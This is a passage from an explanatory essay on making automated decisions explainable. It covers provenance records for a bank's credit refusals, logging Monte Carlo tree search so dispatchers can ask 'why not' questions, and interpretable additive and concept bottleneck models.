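| Estimate | 31 per cent | 26 per cent |

The template already records that the run used the inputs and the model and generated the estimate. If a placeholder has two values, such as two input files, the program creates a link for each.

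This arrangement lets programmers log values without learning PROV, while specialists maintain the templates in one place. Moreau and colleagues found that bindings typically take up 40 per cent as much space as the full graph. Huynh and colleagues' software stores only the logged data and constructs a decision's graph when someone needs it. The bank would also have to keep old versions of its templates, or it might fit last year's values into this year's templates.

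The second task is to write a query for each explanation. One query for the refused card might start at the refusal, follow "was derived from" links back through any number of steps, and return every entity labelled "credit report" and the agent responsible for it. The result would include the 580 and the agency's name. Another query would return the estimate and the limit. Both queries depend on the labels, so if the template does not mark the report as a credit report, the first query will not return it even though the data was recorded.

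In the third task the engineer turns the example wording into a sentence plan, a tree of grammatical parts in which some of the words come from the query. A language library then produces the finished sentence. For the applicant, the result might be:

"We refused your application because your estimated risk of non-payment was 31 per cent, above our limit of 20 per cent. The estimate was based partly on a score of 580 from the credit agency."

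A small dictionary adapts the plan to its reader, so the bank's support staff would see "the borrower's" instead of "your". The word "because" is justified for the limit, since the check is a fixed rule that compares two numbers. The graph doesn't show what the model did with the score, so it supports only the word "included" there.

The fourth task is to load the templates, queries, plans and dictionary into a reusable service that runs alongside the main system. The engineer tests the service on sample decisions. In the validation phase, the people responsible for the system judge whether the explanations suit their audience and serve their purpose.

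### Why the score was 580

The applicant asks why her score was so low. A query that starts at the credit report finds only that the report was attributed to the agency. The bank never saw how the agency calculated the score, so its graph doesn't include those steps. If the template has a placeholder for the address the agency matched, the bank can tell her that the report used an old address. Otherwise it can only give her the reference number and suggest that she ask the agency.

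Organisations can use PROV to join their records. The *PROV Model Primer* follows a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart and traces it through records kept by the newspaper, a chart company and a government agency. The bank and the credit agency could connect their graphs in a similar way, but the agency may not want to show the bank how it calculates scores. PLEAD, the research project behind Explainability-by-Design, developed the DXPlain protocol for this situation. The protocol fetches each part of an explanation from the company that holds it and delivers it to the end user without revealing it to the other companies.

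The credit card example that Huynh and colleagues developed with a credit agency can produce a sentence with the words "was impacted by" to link a score to the applicant's salary and a late payment. The verb is a fixed part of the sentence plan, and the plan's query returns every credit record from which the decision was derived, so the sentence would include her salary whether it had raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

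The designer writes "was derived from" into the template before the system makes any decisions, so the link appears in every applicant's graph. In the small decision tree discussed earlier, the program refused the applicant because of her income and job, without checking her score. A template that linked the refusal to all the inputs would still show it as derived from the score. In the earlier loan study, Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that data passed to a model may not have influenced the decision, and call this kind of record "syntactic usage".

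The graph also doesn't show how the risk model works internally. Tsakalakis and colleagues say that applicants may need to know the weights of the factors in a decision, which their provenance record could not capture. *The dual function of explanations*, by Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, says that PLEAD can include information about a model's internal processing if another method has recorded it. The bank could, for example, calculate SHAP values on the day of the decision and add them to the graph, but they would still be a post-hoc explanation.

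A third gap is that software does not automatically record decisions people make outside it. The loan study identified 13 categories of explanation and supported eight. It left out fairness because there was no agreed definition, and it could not explain how the lender had chosen its threshold because that happened outside the software. The bank's graph likewise does not show how managers chose its limit. PROV can represent the meeting at which they chose it, but someone has to enter the meeting and the reasons.

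The bank can also follow provenance links forward, from a report to the decisions that used it. If the agency admits that it mixed up two people, the bank can find every decision that relied on the faulty report. Steven Wark and colleagues describe a military example in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers. Their system helps one operator supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. When an intelligence report changes, the system traces the effects and explains why the operator should reconsider a vehicle's task.

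### What the sentences cost

Huynh and colleagues tried their method on credit card applications and on the allocation of school places in England. An explanation for a parent might say that their child ranked 33rd by distance from the preferred school, which had admitted only the first 18 on that criterion. The two projects produced the following:

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
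| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Development time in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit card project came first, and the time reported for it includes some work on the service itself. The researchers therefore consider two hours per sentence more representative, and they call it an upper bound because they had no graphical tools. It may be too low for anyone else, because three of the researchers did the engineering themselves. They estimated the time from the dates of their first and last saved changes and the share of the week each of them spent on the project. Both decision systems were simulations, and the figures exclude the requirements phase, the validation and the work of connecting the service to a real system.

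A rough formula for the total is

hours = n × s × h,

where n is the number of explanation types, s the sentences in each and h the hours per sentence. Taking each requirement as one type, the school project needed 3 sentences at 2 hours each, or 6 hours per type. The credit card project needed about 4.9 sentences at 6.5 hours, or nearly 32 hours per type. With a working day of 7.5 hours, this gives:

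| Explanation types | At the school project's rate | At the credit card project's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 days | 42 days |
| 50 | 40 days | 211 days |
| 200 | 160 days | 846 days |

The number of applicants hardly affects these totals, because the bank writes each plan only once. Two projects are too few to show whether the effort grows linearly, but reuse should reduce it. In the credit card project, 11 queries served 22 sentence plans. For the school project, the service needed no further development, and the engineers copied the dictionary, mainly changing words such as "borrower" to "guardian".

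Contrastive questions could push the time needed back up. A system with k possible outcomes has k(k − 1) pairs of fact and foil. The bank's four outcomes (approve, approve with a lower limit, refer to staff and refuse) make 12 pairs, but an agent with 20 possible actions has 380. At 6 hours each, 380 explanations would take 304 days. A plan with a placeholder for the foil could cover many pairs at once if the reasons have the same form.

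Huynh and colleagues also had to revise earlier work 13 times. Sometimes a sentence needed data that the templates had not captured. In a simulation, the engineers could add a placeholder and run the decision again, but the bank could not do this for real decisions it had already made.

### What staff thought of the explanations

The loan study did not test whether its audience would accept the explanations. In the later project, the researchers held focus groups and interviews with eight people from the credit agency Experian and four from Southampton City Council's school admissions team. Huynh and colleagues describe the participants as overwhelmingly positive about the explanations' usefulness. According to Tsakalakis and colleagues, everyone in the focus groups thought the explanations went further than existing practice, because they were either more detailed or better tailored to the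 recipient.

Some of these participants answer the public's questions, so their opinion is useful. But they worked for the project's partners, which had helped to design the explanations, and none took part as a refused applicant or a disappointed parent. The results show that staff at two organisations thought the explanations were better than those their organisations already gave, but do not show whether recipients understood them.

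An applicant might also object to how little the bank chose to tell her. In the sample explanations, the applicant learns that the bank declined the loan because of a negative credit history, and sees a list of late payments. The bank's staff also learn that the score was 715 against a threshold of 750, and why the bank rejected a loan on other terms. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge a tension between what applicants need and what companies want to disclose. Better provenance would not have put the missing figures in the applicant's letter, because the bank already had them.

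### Fixed sentences or a language model

Huynh and colleagues considered generative AI but decided against it because generative models sometimes produce false or biased statements. Their explanations had to meet a legal duty, so they had to be precise, serve a specific purpose and not mislead anyone. With a fixed plan, a lawyer can approve the wording once, and every letter will use it.

The main argument against fixed plans is that they cover only the questions someone foresaw. If the applicant asks whether her old address also affected the £500 offer, the bank may have all the relevant data but no plan for producing the answer. A language model could draft one from the graph in seconds. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) describes a prototype chatbot that adds provenance to the model's prompt so that users can ask about particular parts of the provenance.

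A structured record appears to improve such drafts. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) used a language model to explain the results of optimisation software, giving it either a set of conflicting constraints or a graph showing how the reasons were connected. With the graph, the explanations were 20 per cent more complete and about as readable. In one example, the graph-based explanation mentioned all eight reasons, while the other mentioned three.

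Besides leaving out a reason, an explanation might add one. The chatbot can combine provenance with the language model's general knowledge, which its developers present as an advantage, but this could be a serious fault in a refusal letter. The model might add that missed payments often lower a credit score, which is generally true, and leave the applicant believing that she had missed one. Developers can tell a model to use only the supplied facts, omit none and preserve every number, as the prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) does, but they still have to check the output against these instructions.

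Such checks need to compare the draft with the record. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that text closer to a human-written reference was not necessarily better grounded in the source data. A program could easily catch a letter that gave the risk as 13 per cent instead of 31, but it would have more trouble detecting that "included a score of 580" had become "because of your score of 580".

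Fixed plans can be wrong too. The sentence about what "impacted" a credit score would overstate the evidence in the same way for every applicant. Fixed plans also don't protect against bad data. In Tsakalakis and colleagues' sample letter about a school place, the numbers of children admitted under the five criteria add up to 185, but the letter gives the last admitted child's rank as 175th. But the bank can correct a fixed plan once, whereas it has to look for a language model's mistakes in each new draft.

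Some recent systems combine the two approaches. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a formal reasoning program draws the conclusions, templates produce the explanation, and a language model answers follow-up questions. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) likewise limits the role of language generation, which does not determine the clinical content. The bank could similarly use a fixed plan for the refusal and a language model for later questions, with staff checking the most important answers. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV to record which model version drafted a text and who approved or changed it, and the bank could record the provenance of its letter in the same way.

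The bank could also use a language model earlier, to draft the templates, queries and sentence plans for engineers and lawyers to check. That could greatly reduce the two hours per sentence while keeping the final wording fixed.

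## Recording search and planning when most options were never tried

A planner is a program that chooses actions by simulating what might follow from them. It works out most of its steps as it runs, so they can't be laid out in advance as they are in a provenance template. The planner can save its search tree, the branching record of the action sequences it tried, which is a natural decision log. But the tree records some options in much more detail than others, because a good planner spends little time on options that look bad.

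Suppose a passenger books a trip on a shared minibus service, and vans A, B and C could all collect her. The planner has to assign one without knowing what requests will come next. Even with three vans, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign 30 requests, so the planner can try only a tiny fraction.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses

Monte Carlo tree search is a widely used method for such problems. It estimates the value of each option from a sample of simulated futures, and it can stop at any time and return the best option so far. Each simulation has four steps:

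1. In selection, the program starts from the present situation and moves down the tree, choosing an action at each node.
2. In expansion, it reaches the edge of the tree and adds a node for a situation that the tree doesn't yet contain.
3. In simulation, it plays out the future from the new node, often with random choices, and calculates a reward, such as a score for trips completed on time.
4. In back-propagation, it goes back up the path, updating the average reward and adding one to the visit count at each node.

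Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the best-known rule for selection, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each node, the program chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average reward from action a so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the node. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant c sets its size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a common choice for c is √2, or about 1.41. After 1,000 simulations, the three vans might stand as follows:

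| Van | Simulations | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 912 | 0.80 | 0.123 | 0.923 |
| B | 62 | 0.45 | 0.472 | 0.922 |
| C | 26 | 0.20 | 0.729 | 0.929 |

The next simulation goes to van C, although it has the worst average. Suppose that simulation earns a reward of 0. Van C's average falls to 0.193 and its total to 0.908, so the following simulation goes to van A. When time runs out, Kocsis and Szepesvári's program picks the action with the highest average reward. Many other versions pick the one with the most visits. Here both rules lead to van A, but they can lead to different choices, so the log should record which one the planner used.

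### Why the log is thinnest where people ask

Kocsis and Szepesvári describe their main idea as sampling actions selectively. If a program can ignore half the actions at every step, looking ten steps ahead takes about a thousandth of the work. They prove that the expected number of visits to an inferior action grows only with the logarithm of the total number of visits, and that the chance of a wrong final choice tends to zero. In artificial games with two moves at each turn, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible endings.

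The method therefore works well in large spaces because it explores only a small part of them. In the example, 91 per cent of the simulations begin with van A. If the 26 simulations for van C divide evenly among the three vans that could take the next request, each of those options gets about nine simulations, and each option for the request after that gets about three. The tree therefore holds far more information for answering a dispatcher who asks "Why A?" than for answering one who asks "Why not C?", where C is the foil.

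Some methods that skip branches avoid this problem. Alpha-beta pruning, long used in chess programs, skips a branch only after proving that nothing in it can change the choice of move, and that proof justifies not searching it. Monte Carlo tree search neglects branches on only statistical grounds, so it may miss a sequence in which one precise reply changes the outcome.

### An explainer for transport dispatchers

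An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for this kind of dispatching. Their planner assigns each request to a vehicle, subject to hard limits such as the number of seats and the longest permitted ride. The explainer turns a dispatcher's question into a formula in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. In this language, A means "in every future", E "in at least one future", G "at every step" and F "at some step". The question of whether the passenger will arrive on time becomes

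AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d the time she requested and t_a the permitted delay. The program checks the formula against the nodes of the saved tree. A single late arrival makes the formula false, so the explainer also calculates how often the passenger would be late and by how much. In a sample answer based on about 150 simulated scenarios, she is late about 10 per cent of the time, by 19 to 27 minutes, because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first.

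This percentage comes from the nodes that the search expanded. The search returns more often to futures that look good, so the percentage may not match the real probability that she will be late.

The explainer handles three types of question:

| Type | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Will the passenger arrive too late? | The saved tree |
| Contrastive | Why didn't this other vehicle get the request? | The saved tree, checked first for broken hard limits and then for efficiency |
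| Tree expansion | Can you tell me more about using this other vehicle? | A new search that starts from the alternative |

For the last type, the program finds the poorly explored node, copies it into a new tree and runs Monte Carlo tree search from there. In one sample answer, the program reports that it examined 74 new scenarios and that the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes too early in 84 per cent of them.

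The sample answer to a contrastive question gives the recommended vehicle a score of 192 and the alternative a score of 35, but doesn't state how many simulations either score is based on. A dispatcher therefore can't tell whether the alternative did badly over many simulations or only a few, and may not realise that it would be worth asking for more search.

An and colleagues tested the explainer with 82 people recruited by mass email and Slack. Each participant saw five dispatching scenarios with three kinds of explanation. One was a map of vehicles and passengers that marked any broken rules, similar to what dispatchers' screens show now. Another was a diagram of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The third was the explainer's text. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood each explanation, how satisfying and complete they found it, and how much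 it helped them assess the planner's reliability.

The text received higher average ratings than the map and the diagram on all four questions in all five scenarios. Its lead was larger among the 40 per cent of participants who knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search. This is good evidence that people prefer a written answer to a picture of a search tree. But only the text let participants choose their own questions, so the study can't separate the effect of the logic from that of plain wording or interaction. About 73 per cent of participants were unfamiliar with this type of transport service, so they were very unlikely to be dispatchers. The survey also didn't test whether participants understood the answers correctly.

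The ratings hardly distinguish the three question types. For sufficient detail, for example, the averages ranged from 4.28 to 4.35, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0. The questions participants chose to ask are more informative. They mostly picked factual questions in the first three scenarios, but picked contrastive ones much more often in the last two, which had more vehicles. Participants thus seem to want "why not?" answers more when there are more options, which is also when the search has to run fewer simulations of each.

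### Questions in the user's own words

The 2024 explainer accepts only questions that fit its templates. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model assigns each question about a particular plan to one of 26 types and writes the logical formula. A program then evaluates the formula on the tree, and a language model words the answer. On 620 test questions, Llama 3.1 scored 68 per cent on an automatic measure of factual consistency with this system, compared with 26 per cent when it answered by itself. Experts still have to define the question types and write the scoring functions for each new application.

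*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that does not use the formulas. The planner saves its tree at each decision, with visit counts, estimated values, available actions and the results of transitions. A language model converts the user's question into a short structured description that gives the question type and the state, action or path it concerns. The system then checks whether the saved tree holds enough evidence to answer the question. If not, it runs more simulations from the relevant node. Finally, the language model writes an answer from the statistics.

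Lu and colleagues tested this on 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

| Test | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | 18 of 21 | 85.7 per cent |
| Target state | 20 of 21 | 95.2 per cent |
| Target action | 15 of 21 | 71.4 per cent |
| Target path | 19 of 21 | 90.5 per cent |
| Whether the tree could answer the question | 21 of 21 | 100 per cent |
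| Explanation passed all content checks | 15 of 21 | 71.4 per cent |

With so few questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 71.4 per cent runs from about 50 to 86 per cent. The answerability check used hand-built rules with a person involved, so its perfect result doesn't show that a language model can recognise gaps in a tree. Lu and colleagues didn't evaluate the added search separately, reasoning that the earlier steps already specify where it should begin. But one of those steps identified the wrong action in six of 21 cases, and a system that mistakes the action may search the wrong branch and then explain it convincingly.

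The content checks covered only whether key items were present, such as the chosen action and a mention of risk, so they didn't establish that the explanation was right. The counts in the text also differ slightly from those in the results table. In the text, 15 answers mentioned the agent's action and 16 of 18 mentioned the user's, while the table gives 16 of 21 and 19 of 19.

### One sound record and one faulty answer

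The example that Lu and colleagues print shows what such checks can miss. A user asks why the agent chose Left in state 6. The answer explains that Left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, and that the agent rejected Down and Right because of their high risk rates of 34.1 and 60.0 per cent. A few lines below, the same answer lists these figures:

| Action | Risk rate | Average value |
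|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.4 per cent | −0.733 |
| Down | 78.4 per cent | −0.789 |
| Right | 60.0 per cent | −0.761 |

Down's risk rate can't be both 34.1 and 78.4 per cent. If it were 34.1, Down would be the safest of the three, and its risk would be no reason to reject it. The answer also omits Up. Lu and colleagues point out the missing action and say the answer is too long, but they don't discuss the conflicting figures.

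The rules of the game help to show which figure is wrong. On the standard four-by-four map in Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, state 6 has holes on its left and right, and ice above and below. Czech Technical University's *Gymnasium* explains that on slippery ice the agent moves in the chosen direction or to either side of it, each with a probability of one in three. If the example uses this map, an agent that chooses Down immediately falls into a hole two times in three, so 78.4 per cent is plausible and 34.1 per cent is not.

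The same calculation shows that the answer is also wrong to present Left as better than Right. An agent that chooses either action may slide up, down or in the chosen direction, where there is a hole. The two choices have equivalent consequences, so the differences between their risk rates and average values come from random sampling. Left did have the highest average, but it was in effect tied with Right.

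A program could detect the first error by comparing every number in the answer with the saved tree, and the omission of Up by listing the available actions. To detect the tie, it would need a measure of how precise each average was.

### Rejected as worse or hardly examined

In the earlier example, van C averaged 0.20 over 26 simulations. Now suppose that the designers had made the planner less inclined to explore by setting c to 0.2 instead of 1.41, and that van C averaged 0.20 in its first two simulations. Its total after 1,000 simulations would be

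0.20 + 0.2 × √(6.91 / 2) = 0.57,

well below van A's 0.80. The planner would not try van C a third time until it had run about 66 million simulations. A log that kept only averages would show 0.20 under either setting, although the planner had tested van C reasonably well under one and hardly at all under the other.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how much this matters. If van C were really as good as van A, with a true average of 0.80, the chance of it averaging 0.20 or less over n independent simulations would be at most

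exp(−2n × 0.6²).

This is less than one in 100 million for 26 simulations and 24 per cent for two. The calculation is only approximate for a search tree, because the choices lower down change as the search gathers more results, but it is enough to distinguish "C was worse" from "C started badly and the planner stopped trying it".

In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) use this kind of information in a prototype for two board games. The prototype calculates confidence intervals for the values of moves and uses them to describe some moves as "definitely worse", others as "probably worse" and others as possibly equal. They leave open how to explain why the search did not explore a particular branch more deeply.

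A log can support several different answers to "Why not van C?", provided that it holds the right data:

| What happened | What the log must hold | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit excluded van C | The limit and the values the program compared with it | Van C had no free seat |
| The search rejected van C as worse | Number of simulations, average reward and spread of rewards for each van | Van C did much worse than van A in 26 simulations |
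| The search hardly examined van C | The same, plus the order of the results, the constant c and any advance rating | Van C did badly twice and the planner didn't return to it |
| The vans were nearly equal | Number of simulations, average reward and spread of rewards for each van | The planner found no clear difference |

The simplest way to obtain nearly all of this is to log every simulation in order, with its path and reward. A program can then rebuild the tree as it stood at any moment, including when van A overtook another van. At roughly 100 bytes each, 1,000 simulations take about 100 KB. The designers could instead store the random seed and replay the search, but they would also need to record how many simulations it completed. A search with a two-second limit may complete fewer on a busy computer, and a replay that runs more simulations could end with a different choice.

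### When the search comes after the question

Suppose the planner simulated sending van C twice, then sent van A. An hour later, the dispatcher asks why it didn't send van C. The program runs 500 more simulations, in which van C averages 0.35. These give the dispatcher good evidence that van A was the better choice, but they can't be part of why the planner chose it, because they were run afterwards. The planner chose van A because van A had averaged 0.80 and van C had done badly in its only two simulations.

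If the 500 simulations had averaged 0.85 instead, the choice would look like a mistake, but the reason for it would be the same. The extra search therefore helps to judge the decision but doesn't explain how the planner made it. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues similarly separate explanations of a decision, of the algorithm that made it and of the environment in which it acts. Van C's two original simulations show how the algorithm behaved, while the 500 new ones mainly show what would probably have happened on the road. Baier and Kaisers call any explanation given after the search has finished "post hoc", including one read from the saved tree. The saved tree still differs from the new search, because it holds the evidence the planner had when it chose.

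Extra search can contribute to a decision if it happens early enough. Baier and Kaisers's prototype has a "think about" command that lets a user make the program search a neglected move further before anyone acts on its recommendation. The command is designed for moves that did badly by chance in their first few samples. If the dispatcher uses such a command while van A is still parked, and the planner then confirms or changes its choice, the added simulations are part of the reason for the final decision. The log should include them and the dispatcher's request.

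In both cases, the program should store the new search separately from the original. If it added the 500 simulations to the saved tree, the entry for van C would show 502, and an auditor would conclude that the planner had examined van C thoroughly in the original search. The new search should also start from the vehicle positions, bookings and traffic forecast that the planner had when it made its choice. Otherwise it will evaluate the options under the road conditions of an hour later.

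Later searches arguably deserve more weight than this. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why a program recommends a timid move when it could capture the queen. The capture leads to a bad exchange, and the program's chess knowledge steered the search away from it, so the search tree contains almost nothing about it. They argue that the best explanation may then lie in moves the program never explored, and they propose constructing searches that could have happened. They also warn against judging the original search in hindsight, because it may have made the best use of its limited time even if the new search proves the student right.

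In the chess example, a new search may well uncover the kind of danger that the program's knowledge reflected, but it is harder to establish that this danger was the actual reason the program neglected the capture. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, used a neural network to give each move a rating, P, before searching it. Its search added a bonus proportional to P / (1 + n), where n is the number of times the move had been visited, so a move with a very low rating might get no simulations. A log can record that rating, which is the immediate reason the search neglected the move. But the reason for the low rating lies in the network's own computation, which the search tree doesn't record.

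## Building models whose computation can be read as the explanation

Replaying a neural network's decision recovers its internal values, but in an ordinary network nobody has established what those values represent. Designers can avoid this problem by building a model from parts people can understand, so that the calculation behind a decision also explains it. This is fairly easy for a credit application with a few meaningful entries, and much harder for text or images.

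### A credit score made of separate terms

An additive model gives each feature its own term and adds the terms together. Hastie and Tibshirani proposed the general form in 1986, according to Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a starting value, and each of the other functions is a curve that training fits to one feature. The curves can bend, so the one for agency scores might fall steeply between 500 and 650 and then level off. Anyone at the bank could plot the curve to see its shape.

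Suppose the bank replaces its opaque risk model with an additive model of three features. The model adds up log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, because any total then converts to a risk between 0 and 100 per cent. For the refused applicant, the sum might be:

| Part | Her entry | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Agency score | 580 | +0.7 |
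| Income | Low | +0.4 |
| Time at address | Short | +0.1 |
| Total | | −0.8 |

A total of −0.8 corresponds to a risk of 31 per cent. The bank's limit is 20 per cent, or a total of −1.39, so the system refuses her. If the term for her agency score were zero, the total would be −1.5, a risk of 18 per cent, and she would get the card. If only the income term were zero, the risk would be 23 per cent, from a total of −1.2, and the system would still refuse her.

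The model also makes it easy to compare two people. Her brother has the same income, and we can assume he has lived at his address for as long as she has at hers. His agency score of 690 contributes −0.2, so his total is −1.7, which converts to 15 per cent. Their other terms are equal, so the difference of 0.9 between their totals comes entirely from their agency scores.

The bank doesn't need LIME or SHAP to estimate these terms, because they are the exact numbers the model added up. It doesn't have to log them either, because anyone with her three entries and the right version of the curves can recompute them.

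How much a term changes the risk depends on which terms have already been added. Adding 0.7 to the starting value raises the risk by about 10 percentage points, but adding it after the other two terms raises it by 13. The bank should therefore show her the terms as points rather than as percentages, with the pass mark beside them.

A purely additive model also can't make a low agency score count more for people with low incomes. Gao and colleagues describe an extension that adds a term for each pair of features. A method called the explainable boosting machine can fit this extended model efficiently. If the term for score and income adds 0.3, the bank can tell the applicant that the 0.3 comes from the combination, whereas SHAP would divide it between the two features. But the number of pairs grows from three with three features to 190 with 20, and few people would read 190 charts.

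### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that in high-stakes areas such as bail and medicine, organisations should use models whose computation can be read as the explanation, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. One of her arguments is that a separate explanatory model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model everywhere, the organisation could simply use it instead. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing.

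Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may not describe how the model computes them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never used race.

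Opaque models also cause practical problems. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, which would make it hard for them to adjust the score sensibly.

The logical argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. The statement "With an income of £32,000, the same model would have approved you" can be exactly true of an opaque model without describing how it treats other cases. Rudin replies that such statements are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ between people. They also don't help a loan officer who has relevant information that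 the model lacks. With the additive model, the officer can see that a short time at an address added 0.1 and disregard it if the applicant moved to care for a parent.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that readable models need not make more mistakes, especially when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

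Rudin's other main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. To find such a list, CORELS minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

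If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

Beating COMPAS doesn't show that a three-rule model can match the best modern network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, its formula would probably be readable if the company published it. But Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting rearrest.

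Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The bank could do this with little extra work by training both kinds of model on the same past applications. If the opaque model classified 9,050 out of 10,000 new cases correctly and the additive model 9,020, managers would know that they were giving up readability to get 30 more cases right.

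The strongest replies concern data without meaningful features. An additive model of a photograph would have a readable curve for every pixel, but no single pixel means anything. Gao and colleagues write that additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. They also report that Hou and colleagues in 2025 compared ordinary networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection has a curve that people can plot. As models or inputs grew, the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks often performed worse, and training them was slow and unstable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

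Designers can also leave the network opaque but train it to supply a reason that someone can test. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) give a network a second output that marks a set of features as sufficient for its prediction. Training reruns the network with the other features changed, and penalizes both changes in the prediction and large sets. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary networks on images and text, and the method avoids the hard search for a short reason after the decision. Training doesn't guarantee that the marked features are sufficient, so the bank would still need to check the reason in the applicant's letter.

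### Concept bottlenecks and the need to name things first

A concept bottleneck brings some of the readability of an additive model to raw data. Suppose the bank wants to assess applicants from two years of account transactions. One network, g, reads the transactions x and estimates how strongly each of a short list of named concepts applies. A second and usually simpler stage, f, predicts the result from those estimates alone:

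ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For the applicant, g might return 0.9 for "irregular income", 0.7 for "rising debt" and 0.1 for "missed payments". If f starts at −2.15 and gives the three concepts weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the total is again −0.8. If she objects that the "debt" was money she had moved between her own accounts, an employee can set that concept to zero. This lowers the total to −1.5, and the system approves her. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. The log should record the concept values before and after it, and the employee's name.

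Training needs the right answer for every concept as well as for the final result, so there are two losses, or measures of error. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to use them. In independent training, each stage learns from correct labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

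λ · L_c(ĉ, c) + L_y(ŷ, y)

where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y the error on the result, and λ the weight given to the concepts. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle units have no meaning.

Somebody has to choose the concepts and label examples of them before training starts. A standard collection of bird photographs, for instance, comes with 112 attributes for telling 200 species apart. As with its log schema, the bank has to decide what will matter before it sees the cases. If nobody thought to include "works as a locum", the model may treat a pharmacist's regular but varied earnings as irregular income, and nobody can intervene to switch on a concept the model doesn't have.

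A missing concept can reduce accuracy, because f never receives that concept's information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as fundamentally limited by the chosen set of concepts. But a missing concept may also have no visible effect on accuracy, which can be worse for someone relying on the explanation.

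### When a named unit carries something else

Leakage occurs when the units for named concepts carry other information that helps with the prediction. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Without leakage, the model should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent.

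The researchers trained the stages in sequence, so the first stage was trained without any information about odd and even numbers. But its exact probabilities carried extra information, which the second stage learned to use. For "is a five", a three might get 0.02 and a seven 0.0001. Both values mean "no", but the difference between them preserves something about the digit's shape.

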